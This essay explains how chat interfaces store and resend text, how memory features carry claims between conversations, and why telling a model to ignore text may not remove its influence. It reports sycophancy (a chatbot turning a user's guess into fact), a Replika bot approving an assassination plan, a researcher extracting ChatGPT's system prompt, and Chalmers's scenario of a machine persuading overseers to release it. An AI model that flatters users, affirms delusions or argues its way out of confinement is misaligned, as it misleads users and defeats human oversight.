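# Separating Model Outputs from User Cognition in Language Model Interfaces

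## How a chat interface carries text between a model and its reader

A large language model is a computer program that receives text and produces more text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and then offer them through a chat interface, a page or an app where a person types a message and reads the answer. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google all work this way. People use them to draft letters, look things up or talk over a quarrel at work, and what they read can change what they believe, prefer or decide. Such a change counts as influence if the model's output caused it.

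The reader also writes the next message. If an answer persuades a user that a colleague bears a grudge, the user will probably take the grudge for granted in the next question, and the model will then answer a question that its own output helped to shape. Anyone who wants to keep the model's output separate from the user's thinking has to know what text the software stores, where, and for how long.

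### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

Software splits text into tokens before the model receives it. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. The model's answer also consists of tokens. Some models first produce "reasoning" tokens, which do not appear in the answer on the screen.

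The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it writes its next answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The window holds the messages from both sides, any documents or images the user attaches, the results of tools such as a web search, and the answer itself as the model writes it. OpenAI also uses the term for the maximum number of tokens that fit, so a "million-token context window" can hold up to a million tokens.

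Most current Claude models have a context window of a million tokens, and the others have 200,000. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, and an ordinary conversation uses a tiny part of that. A remark from the first message is therefore normally still in the window at the fiftieth, where it can affect the answer through attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. When a very long conversation runs out of room, a chat app may drop the oldest text or replace earlier parts with a summary, which can keep a claim but lose the "perhaps" that came with it. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows.

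Some of the text in the window comes from the company that operates the product. A system prompt is a set of instructions and background information that the company places ahead of the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the others. In most products, then, the window contains text that the reader did not write and may be unable to read. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but a system prompt could still bias answers unintentionally.

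### Why a model that keeps nothing seems to remember

The model retains nothing of the conversation between one answer and the next. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the same default (an API is the channel through which other software sends requests to the model). The model appears to have memory because the interface resends the conversation history, meaning all the earlier messages, at each turn.

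In an example from Anthropic's guide, a program sends the greeting "Hello, Claude", which is 12 input tokens, and the model answers "Hello!". To ask for a description of language models, the program then sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question together, for a total of 30 input tokens. On the next turn it would send all of that again, along with the model's description, so each answer becomes part of the input for the next one.

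The programmer can also write the earlier "assistant" messages by hand, as the guide does in its own example. The model then receives statements labeled as its own that it never produced, and it has no separate record to check the transcript against. A chatbot that writes "as I mentioned earlier" appears to be remembering, but it is continuing the transcript, which it processes the same way whether or not the contents are accurate.

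Both companies can also store the history on their servers, so a program only has to send the new message. For Claude this is a trial feature, and a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's stored conversations don't expire as quickly. The earlier text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills for all the previous tokens in a chain of responses each time.

### How memory enters a new conversation

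A new conversation starts with an empty history. Memory is information about a user that the product stores and inserts into later conversations. The main products combine several forms of memory.

Saved facts are the simplest form of memory. When ChatGPT gained them in early 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the instruction behind them in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Under that instruction, the model could address a note to a tool named "bio", and the note would appear in the context of future conversations. Gemini users can type facts into a settings page or ask for them to be saved during a chat. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Remember that I don't own a car". Claude now saves facts without being asked, under a system that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 and described in *Claude's memory works everywhere,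 and you decide what's in it*. Claude adds to a set of short topic files during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the new date will be available in the next chat. By default Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, though users can choose to include most of them.

A written profile is a summary that software composes from many conversations. ChatGPT has had one since April 2025. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a rebuilt version in 2026, describes a background process that reviews past chats and updates what the product stores about the user, without being asked to remember anything. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaced a list of single facts.

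In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the most detailed outside look at such a profile, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on Embrace The Red. He got ChatGPT to print its system prompt. Below the list of saved facts, he found notes on how he liked his answers, notes on past topics, and a list of "insights" about him, such as his occupation and city. Many entries had a confidence rating, and every rating he saw was "high". The prompt also included everything he had typed in about 40 recent chats, but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger warned that a model asked to print its instructions can invent some of them, but he got similar results from two accounts. OpenAI has since changed the system, so the layout he found may no longer exist.

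The profile can affect an answer even when the user isn't thinking about it. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned the town before. A model's account of its own output is weak evidence, but the town also appeared in his profile when Willison had ChatGPT print it.

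Retrieval leaves old conversations in place and fetches passages from them when they seem relevant. On paid Claude plans, the user can ask about an earlier discussion, and the search then appears as a step in the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini draws on past chats even if the user doesn't mention them, a feature Google began extending to free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*. Rehberger found no sign that ChatGPT could search old chats in 2025. OpenAI says in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

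Stored information, whatever its form, reaches the model as text in the context window and does not change the model itself. Separately, OpenAI may use personal chats to train its models if the user leaves that setting on. The reader cannot always tell which stored text was in the window. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal context below an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

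### One guess over three turns

In an invented exchange, Anna tells a chatbot that her colleague Tom has not answered her last two emails. She guesses that he is annoyed about the budget cut she proposed, and asks how to approach him. The model replies that Tom's annoyance about the budget is understandable and suggests a friendly opening line. Its only evidence that Tom is annoyed is Anna's guess, which it presents as fact.

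In her second message, Anna writes that because Tom is annoyed about the budget, she wonders whether to leave him out of next month's planning group. The interface sends the model this message with the whole conversation history. The claim that Tom is annoyed now appears three times in the context window, as a guess in Anna's first message, a statement in the model's reply and a premise in her second message. The model's next reply lists the pros and cons of leaving Tom out but includes no question about how Anna knows he is annoyed.

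In the third turn Anna asks the chatbot to remember the situation, because she will come back to it when the planning starts. The product saves a line to memory. A month later she opens a new chat and asks for help with a list of invitations.

| Point in the exchange | Context window | Memory | Anna's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | Her guess and the model's restatement of it as fact | Nothing about Tom | A guess that seems to have found support |
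| After turn 2 | The guess, the restatement, her premise, and advice that rests on it | Nothing about Tom | A settled belief and half a plan |
| After turn 3 | The whole exchange | "Tom is annoyed with the user about the budget" | The belief and the plan |
| New chat, a month later | The saved line and her new question | The same line | The belief, perhaps without its origin |

There has been no new evidence about Tom since the first message, and he may have been on leave. Yet the claim has become firmer at each step. In the new chat, the model receives it as a plain fact about the user's life, without the conversation that shows how it arose.

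If a product's memory stored only what users type, as in the record of recent chats that Embrace The Red described, it would not include the model's restatement. In September 2025, Willison found this omission somewhat reassuring because it made a bad answer less likely to spoil the next conversation. But it would not help Anna much, because her second message repeats the model's version in her own words. The record would still contain "Tom is annoyed about the budget", with Anna as its apparent source.

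### Sycophancy and the feedback loop

The model's first reply to Anna is a mild case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. If Anna had pasted in an angry email from Tom about the budget, the same reply would have been a fair reading of it.

In the feedback loop, the model's output changes the reader, whose next message then changes the model's next output. Anna's second message closes the loop. The loop does not depend on sycophancy, and it can carry a correction as easily as an error. If the model had asked whether Tom might be away, Anna could have expressed that doubt in her next message, or reported that he was in Portugal until Monday. Two turns in one conversation are enough to create the loop without stored memory, which extends it from one conversation to the next.

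Suppose Anna learns that Tom was away and wants to remove the mistake. A new chat starts without the old exchange, but the saved line can still be added to it. Deleting the old chat may not remove the line either, because both ChatGPT and Claude can keep a saved memory after the conversation it came from is deleted. Claude's earlier system, a summary refreshed every 24 hours, did drop material from deleted chats. OpenAI tells users who want to remove information fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but leaves the source in place. Anthropic lets users delete single entries or reset the whole memory.

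Now suppose that Anna never learns where Tom was, but clears everything anyway for privacy. She opens a blank chat and types that her colleague Tom is annoyed with her about the budget. The claim is now back in the context window, and the product may save it to memory again. It can return this way because a designer can clear the context window and the memory, but not what Anna remembers.

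## What it means to contain a model's influence on its reader

Clearing the records leaves Anna's belief in place, so a designer who wants to contain a model's influence has to decide what counts as influence and how much to allow. Banning all influence would make little sense, because people use chatbots to learn or do things they otherwise wouldn't.

### Defining influence and containment

A change in a reader counts as influence only if the model's output caused it. Testing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the output, which can give a different result from comparing the reader before and after. Suppose Anna guessed on Monday that Tom was annoyed and would have forgotten the guess by Tuesday, but the chatbot's reply made her keep believing it. The reply influenced her even though her belief stayed the same. If she would otherwise have asked a friend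 who also thought Tom was annoyed, the chatbot made little difference. Nobody can observe the same person both reading and not reading an answer, so researchers estimate influence by comparing groups of people who received different output.

Containment means keeping influence within limits of subject, size or duration that the reader would accept on reflection. These limits restrict which of her beliefs and decisions the output may affect, how far it may move them (for example, from suspicion to near certainty), or how long the effect may last. "On reflection" means that she knows what has changed and how the output changed it. Her approval doesn't count if it depends on her not knowing where the change came from.

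Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind by argument or appeal. It can fail to influence anyone, and influence can occur without it, as when nobody was trying to convince Anna. Manipulation usually means influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting their vanity. Some people reserve the word for deliberate acts, but Tuor argues in *Dead Cognitions* (2026), an essay he wrote with Claude, that a training process can manipulate people without intending anything, much as pressure can crush a diver. Containment doesn't depend on who is right, because it limits influence whether or not anyone intended it.

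Reliance means acting on output without checking it. A driver who follows a navigation app through an unfamiliar town relies on it, but may remember nothing of the route an hour later. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives three conditions for a deeper kind of dependence. The person adopts a belief at least partly because of the system's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it at later times and in other settings. In the paper's imagined example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps shopping there, and in time he and others come to see him as part of a "posh" group that he never meant to join. By the definition used here, the model has already influenced him on the first shopping trip. The later conditions describe how that influence lasts and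 spreads, and limits on duration and subject apply to this persistence and spread.

### Four test cases

A calculator is a simple example of contained influence. Suppose six friends use one to divide a restaurant bill of £86.40, and it shows £14.40. Its influence is large, because each friend goes from having no figure in mind to being nearly certain of one, and pays it. But the influence is contained, because it concerns one sum and is over by the end of the evening, and any of the friends could redo the division by hand.

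A tutor's influence can last much longer. Suppose a pupil thinks that (a + b)² equals a² + b². Her tutor asks her to try it with 1 and 2, and she gets 9 on one side and 5 on the other. The correction may affect how she does algebra for the rest of her life. The definition permits this change because she wanted help with algebra and can see for herself why the old rule fails. A requirement that all changes be small and short would rule out good teaching. The right limits therefore depend on what the reader came for, and no single threshold will suit everyone.

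Suppose a man with no firm view is writing to his council about a proposed charge for driving into the town centre. He types "The charge will" and accepts the autocomplete suggestion "hurt small shops" to save typing. After accepting a few more suggestions, he has a letter against the charge, and the next week he tells a neighbour that he opposes it. The change is probably smaller than the pupil's, but it concerns a subject he never asked for help with; he only wanted to type faster. Any limit he set on the subjects the model could influence would have excluded this one, and he would probably describe the opinion as his own.

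A companion bot with memory can also influence its user gradually, over many conversations. Suppose a woman tells one about each quarrel with her sister, and the bot later brings the quarrels up again and takes her side. No single reply does much, but after a year she has stopped phoning her sister. A limit on each reply would miss this, so a limit on size has to apply to the accumulated change. Asking her whether she accepts the result doesn't settle the matter, because a year of conversations has shaped the judgement she would use to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers noticed a similar problem in 2010, when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than people, built to see that their values are fulfilled, might do it by changing the values.

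The woman could partly address this by setting the limit before the conversations start. She might decide that the bot may help her calm down after a quarrel but not help her decide whether to see her sister. She could also ask a friend who hasn't followed the chats. Neither method is conclusive, because people sometimes have good reasons to revise their earlier wishes, and the friend may know little about the sister. Without a better test, what someone "would accept on reflection" remains a matter of judgement in cases like this one.

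### Texts, sources and grounds

A designer who tries to contain influence can keep three different things separate, and success with one doesn't guarantee the others.

The most technical of them is the set of texts the model sees. Software selects what goes into the context window, so it can also leave things out. In Brookings' *How to use generative AI without losing your mind*, the researcher Jacob Taylor calls this software the "harness" and stresses that the company controls it in ChatGPT or Claude's app. He wants more people to run open-source harnesses, which let users decide what material the software assembles and where that material accumulates. With such a tool, Anna could keep the saved line about Tom out of new chats.

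Whether the reader knows where a belief came from is a separate matter. Anna may remember that the chatbot called Tom's annoyance understandable, or she may think she worked it out alone. If she remembers, she can give the claim less weight when she learns that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Otherwise, that fact will seem irrelevant to Tom's annoyance. Guingrich and colleagues point out that a belief can depend on a system's output even when the person feels she reached it independently.

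The reader's grounds for judging an idea are the reasons she has from outside the conversation. Anna would have such grounds if she looked at Tom's calendar or asked him. The chatbot can't supply them, because it knows Tom only through her. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to the mother or instructing a lawyer. Much of what people tell chatbots about their lives is equally hard to check, partly because it is interpretation rather than fact.

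These separations don't always occur together. A patient may know that a chatbot suggested her dose but have no way to tell whether it is safe. A student may forget who first showed her a proof but still be able to reconstruct every step. The student is in a better position because she can check the proof herself. But when a reader can't judge a claim herself, its source may be her only clue to how much to trust it.

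### Dividing the credit for a co-written idea

Labels could in principle help readers keep track of sources. Tuor tried this while writing an essay about what he calls "attribution laundering", in which a model does most of the thinking and then credits the user with phrases such as "building on your insight". He used green text for his own ideas, blue for Claude's and black for those that were shared or hard to assign. Claude assigned the colours at first, and Tuor's published list of prompts shows him correcting it. He had to tell Claude that the colour-coding had been his idea. Claude had also credited him with spotting a gap in the research, although Claude had done the literature review. Later he asked why part of the literature section was black, since he thought it should all be blue.

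Even after these corrections, Tuor was unsure where to draw the line. His opinion piece is about his own experience, so it can't show how common the problem is. But he had a full record of the prompts and a strong interest in getting the colours right, so someone who chats for an hour and closes the window will probably be worse at drawing that line.

Better records would not fully remove the difficulty. Anna contributed the guess about Tom, and the chatbot contributed the confirmation and the list of pros and cons. If Anna would not have planned to leave Tom out of the planning group without both contributions, then she and the chatbot are each responsible for the whole plan when responsibility is judged by what would have happened otherwise, and their shares add up to 200 percent. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) offers a term for this kind of thinking, placed between "intention"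 and "extension", and uses drawing and writing with generative systems as its examples.

Containing a chatbot's influence does not require dividing credit for the plan between the chatbot and the user. A researcher could show the chatbot's replies to some people in Anna's position, withhold them from others, and count how many in each group leave Tom out. The difference between the groups measures the replies' influence. An individual user has no comparison group, so it is much harder for her to tell how much a chatbot has changed her mind.

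### The argument that useful output cannot be contained

Chalmers (2010) considered whether people could keep a highly intelligent machine safe by building it inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. He concluded that a "leakproof" version would be impossible or pointless. To be useful to people, the machine must have some effect on them, and even observing the simulation lets information out. If the machine could also talk to its observers, it might persuade them to release it by describing the diseases it would cure. Chalmers added that people would also have to stop information from leaking in, because the machine could use information about human psychology to escape.

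His concern was a superintelligent machine breaking out of confinement, a far more dramatic event than Anna misjudging a colleague. But the same reasoning seems to apply to any chatbot:

1. Useful output changes what a reader believes or does.
2. Containment forbids such change.
3. Contained output is therefore useless.

The first premise is hard to deny if "change" includes small changes. An answer that confirms what a reader already thought can make her more confident, and a program that tidies a spreadsheet changes which spreadsheet she sends. A story read purely for pleasure might be an exception, but that exception doesn't cover most uses of a chatbot.

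The second premise is false under the definition of containment given above, because limits on subject, size and duration are weaker than a ban. The calculator changes what the six friends pay but not their politics. A designer can enforce a limit on subject by letting a system return only a number or a category. Chalmers reached a similarly moderate conclusion about his simulated machine. He thought a perfect seal was impossible, but he expected an imperfect one to give people some time to study early systems before allowing those systems more contact with the world.

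Someone could repair the argument by noting that beliefs are connected. Guingrich and colleagues use a psychological model in which each belief is tied to others, strongly or weakly, and a change in a central belief can spread through the network. If a chatbot correctly tells a man that his chest pains need urgent attention, his plans for work and his view of his own future may change as well. Nobody can limit the answer's effect in advance to his opinion about chest pains. A similar problem arises when people ask what they should want. Someone who asks whether to leave her marriage is inviting a change that could affect almost everything else in her life.

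The repaired argument has some force, but it applies to a narrower class of output. A reader can get all the use she wants from arithmetic, a translation or a museum's opening hours while tightly limiting their influence on her. With advice about her health or relationships, the change that helps her may be the same one that spreads to other subjects, so it will be hard to confine the influence to one subject. She can still limit its size by treating the advice as one opinion among several, or its duration by returning to the question later.

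Chalmers's other precaution, keeping information from leaking into the system, has been followed less closely. Chatbots are trained on human writing, and memory features give them details about each user. Users often want this because it improves the answers.

### Otto's notebook and the boundary of the mind

A more radical objection starts from an earlier paper by Chalmers and another philosopher, Andy Clark. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is about where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count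 as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers concluded that he also believed it before he looked it up, and that his mind includes the notebook.

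If this is right, a chatbot that someone trusts and always has available might also be part of her mind. Its effect on her other beliefs would then be part of her thinking, and there would be no boundary between the model and the reader to defend.

Clark and Chalmers set four conditions, however. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get at its information, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they were less sure that this last condition was necessary. A devoted chatbot user may meet the first two conditions, but she meets the third only if she doesn't question the chatbot's answers. The argument is therefore most plausible for the uncritical readers who most need containment. The last condition is a problem for any new answer, because the user has not seen it before and so cannot have already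 accepted it.

Other philosophers deny that using a tool makes it part of one's mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells connect to a muscle and make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. By the same reasoning, Otto's constant use of the notebook doesn't make it part of his memory.

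Adams and Aizawa therefore want an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that thinking involves "non-derived content", meaning that doesn't rest on social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, while a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from electronic devices such as DVD players and phones, and cite the brain's ability to handle language as evidence. That example is weaker now that computer programs hold conversations, although the programs may still work very differently from brains. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms. She notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that an extended mind is logically possible, so the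 dispute is over whether actual cases exist.

### Delusions spread across a person and a chatbot

Osler takes the middle position that thinking can be spread across a person and her tools to varying degrees, depending on factors such as trust and how personal the tool is. She updates the example of Otto by giving him a chatbot with memory. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, it lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. If it also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember a visit that never took place. In Osler's view, Otto has then done more than accept a false statement, because the error is in the joint process of remembering.

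Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told a companion bot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise", approval that a notebook storing the plan could not have given. Osler argues that the bot was both a tool with which Chail developed his plan and something like a second person who shared his reality.

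A psychiatric assessment found that Chail was suffering from psychosis, and we can't tell from his case what he would have done without the bot. Osler calls it speculative that the bot's approval helped turn his delusion into action. She also says the main lessons hold even if one rejects the theory of distributed thinking. The bot affirmed a false belief over many exchanges, which matters whether the delusion was only in Chail's mind or spread across him and the bot.

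### Causal control without a boundary

Containing a model's influence requires knowing how its output affects the reader and having a point at which someone can intervene. It doesn't require settling whether the output is part of the reader's mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended mind with "embedded cognition", whose supporters deny that anything in the environment is literally part of the mind. Both sides can agree that Otto goes to 53rd Street because of the entry in his notebook, and that he would go somewhere else if the entry were different.

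Interventions of this kind also work within a single system. A company may require one employee to write a cheque and another to sign it. A person who waits until morning before sending an angry email limits the influence of her own temper on her decisions. Anna could likewise ask Tom where he had been, or keep the saved line out of her next chat, without first deciding whether the chatbot was part of her mind.

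The extended-mind thesis affects how harmful an intervention may be and who should be allowed to make it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. On that view the mind's boundary includes the tool, and the case for protecting that boundary is stronger. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explores what the thesis implies for a right to mental integrity. In an example from Osler, a company changes what Otto remembers about himself by moving the record of his past conversations behind a paywall, so that his chatbot answers questions about his favourite places with generic tourist sights.

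According to New Scientist, Clark thinks extending minds into tools is neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries that people who extend their thinking into generative AI become vulnerable if the service fails. A company that wipes a companion bot's memory to limit the bot's influence could cause a similar loss, especially for users who want that connection and have come to depend on it.

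## Why telling a model to ignore text does not remove the text

Anna could tell the chatbot to ignore the saved line about Tom instead of deleting it. This is in-context isolation, which leaves the text in the context window and relies on an instruction to keep it out of the answer. Context separation keeps the text out of the window, for example by starting a new conversation without the saved line. An instruction is more convenient because Anna can add it mid-chat and withdraw it later. How well the instruction works depends on what a model does with the text in its window.

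### How attention weighs text

Most chatbots run on transformers, a kind of neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates those numbers in a series of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads, which all do the same type of calculation but respond to different patterns in the text. When the model is about to produce the next token of its answer, each head goes through five steps:

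1. It computes a query from the numbers at the current position. The query represents, roughly, what kind of information would be useful there.
2. It computes a key for every visible token, meaning the current one and all those before it. The key represents what kind of information that token offers.
3. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the results. After scaling, this gives the token's score, which is high if the query and the key match well.
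4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total for all visible tokens.
5. It computes a value for every visible token, which is the information that token would pass on. It multiplies each value by the token's weight and adds up the products, and the sum becomes part of the numbers at the current position.

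As a formula, step 4 is:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ [e^(score of 1) + e^(score of 2) + … + e^(score of n)]

A chatbot user's 2026 case report on their own experience, co-written with someone who had observed part of it, bases an argument on this step. The number e raised to any power is greater than zero, so every visible token gets a weight above zero, however low its score. An instruction to ignore some text adds more text to the same window, where it can take weight from the unwanted text but can't delete it.

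The report concludes that telling a model to ignore earlier text does not guarantee that the text won't affect its output, and that reliable separation requires a new conversation. According to the report, models often follow such instructions, but the instructions will probably become less reliable as the history grows and as the user switches more often between different kinds of task.

### A worked example

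Suppose a window contains only 100 tokens of personal text and 10 tokens of an instruction to ignore it. An attention head gives each personal token a score of 2 and each instruction token a score of 4. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁴ is about 54.6, each instruction token gets more than seven times the weight of each personal token. But the personal text is ten times as long, so it still gets more than half of the total weight.

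| Score of each personal token | Personal text (100 tokens) | Instruction (10 tokens, score 4) | Personal text's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 × 7.39 = 739 | 10 × 54.6 = 546 | 57.5% |
| −6 | 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 | 10 × 54.6 = 546 | about 0.05% |

In the second row, the personal tokens score −6, and their share almost disappears. An instruction can cause such a drop by changing the query. The current position may attend to the instruction at an early layer, and its queries at later layers may then match the personal text less well. The formula allows this, and training can teach a model to do it.

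### A positive weight need not change the answer

The second row also shows the main objection to the argument. With a weight of 0.05 percent, the personal text barely affects the sum in step 5. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If one token scores far above the others, a tiny change in the scores will leave it ahead. The change could matter if two tokens are almost tied, or if many heads shift the scores in the same direction. But a weight above zero only shows that the text could influence the answer, and computers round sufficiently small weights to zero.

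Models can also learn to disregard text. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a model learned to add numbers from examples surrounded by passages of Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell only slightly as the amount of Shakespeare increased. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that irrelevant information barely affected most models that assess whether a request or an answer is safe. Results are more mixed for factual questions. According to *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant context had no effect on roughly 48 percent of the samples for two open models, Llama and Mistral. None of these models had to ignore text about the user, which is probably harder to disregard because it is often somewhat relevant to the question.

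The size of the attention weight is also a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model used the word in 5 percent of its answers when the word had been unlikely before the instruction, and in 44 percent when it had been very likely. Among the prompts with the most likely words, the forbidden word received about 1.1 percent of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2 percent when it followed the rule.

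Successes and failures differed mostly in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately after attention, pushed harder towards the forbidden word in the failures. The argument from softmax does not cover these networks, although they can determine whether the instruction succeeds.

### Masking text inside the window

The case report omits another way to get a weight of exactly zero. Engineers who run a model themselves can mask chosen tokens by replacing their scores with minus infinity before the softmax step, since e raised to minus infinity counts as zero. Transformers of this kind already use such a mask to stop each token from drawing on later tokens.

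However, a mask has to cover more than the position where the answer appears. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how an irrelevant sentence affects a model's answer to a simple question that follows it. For example, placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. In tests on five open models, they first stopped the heads in the middle layers from attending to the irrelevant text at the answer position, which raised the logit of the correct answer by at most 0.17. Replacing the output of those heads with what it would have been without the irrelevant text recovered 41 to 90 percent of the lost logit.

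This is probably because some of the influence is indirect. The question comes after the irrelevant sentence, so its words can pick up information from that sentence in earlier layers and pass it on. A more selective mask worked better. Kukreja and colleagues identified about ten heads per model, roughly 1 percent of the total, in which attention to irrelevant text was associated with weaker support for the correct answer. Masking the added text in those heads recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across four tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of useful context.

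If engineers hid the text from every later token in every layer, they would also block the indirect paths, which would amount to separating contexts inside a single window. They would also have to mask any answers the model wrote while it still had access to the text, because those answers may repeat it. Anna can't do this in an ordinary chat app, so she has to either tell the model to ignore the text or start a new conversation.

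### Experiments with instructions to disregard text

Some of the most direct tests use models as graders. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had drawn this score at random from below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw it, and the largest average drop was about 0.7 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

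The researchers then warned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that the earlier score and the other details about the revision "MUST NOT influence your judgment". On the one summary they tested, the grade dropped by an average of 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. The warning did remove the grade's tendency to rise with the earlier score. It seems that the score itself no longer affected the grade, but the fact that there had been an earlier evaluation still lowered it.

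The same kind of warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 real marketing messages into three categories. Adding a wrong label for each message to the prompt reduced accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. Even with the warning, the model switched to the supplied label on seven of the 163 messages it would otherwise have labelled correctly, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. Overall accuracy did not show these switches because other messages improved, by chance or for some other reason.

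Results in this research are often mixed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that rewording a tool's description changed how aversive models reported a task to be. Telling the models to treat the wording as "cosmetic" did not remove the effect in two of the four, Gemini and Grok, while Claude Opus seems to have stopped using the tool. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises two other studies with different results. In one, models checking code missed more problems after receiving false assurances, and instructions did not reliably fix this. In the other, models given a wrong reference answer often ignored it without difficulty.

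Anna's situation is closer to that of a user who corrects a misunderstanding. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board. In a small test with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. Their measure of leftover traces fell from 0.100 to zero, and the share of successful answers rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. A Gemini model also judged the answers, so zero means only that this judge found no traces. Lin and colleagues don't regard the instruction as a general solution.

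These results suggest that Anna's instruction would probably help, but not every time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are no longer their companies' newest models, and current ones may do better. But Anna has no easy way to tell whether the instruction worked, because an answer may assume Tom is annoyed without saying so. To find out, she would have to ask the same question in a conversation without the saved line, which would make the instruction unnecessary.

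### The elaboration paradox

The case report argues that replacing a failed short instruction with a more detailed one can backfire. To say exactly what the model should ignore, the user has to describe it, and the description gives the model a well-organised guide to that material. The report calls this the "elaboration paradox". It predicts that, within one context window, longer isolation instructions with more references to the personal material will be accompanied by more use of that material, but it does not test this prediction.

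The attention formula doesn't imply the paradox. In the worked example, doubling the instruction to 20 tokens with the same scores reduces the personal text's share from 57.5 to about 40 percent, because the extra tokens take weight away from it. The paradox is still possible, but only if the added words themselves convey enough of the personal material, or make later queries match it enough better, to outweigh this dilution.

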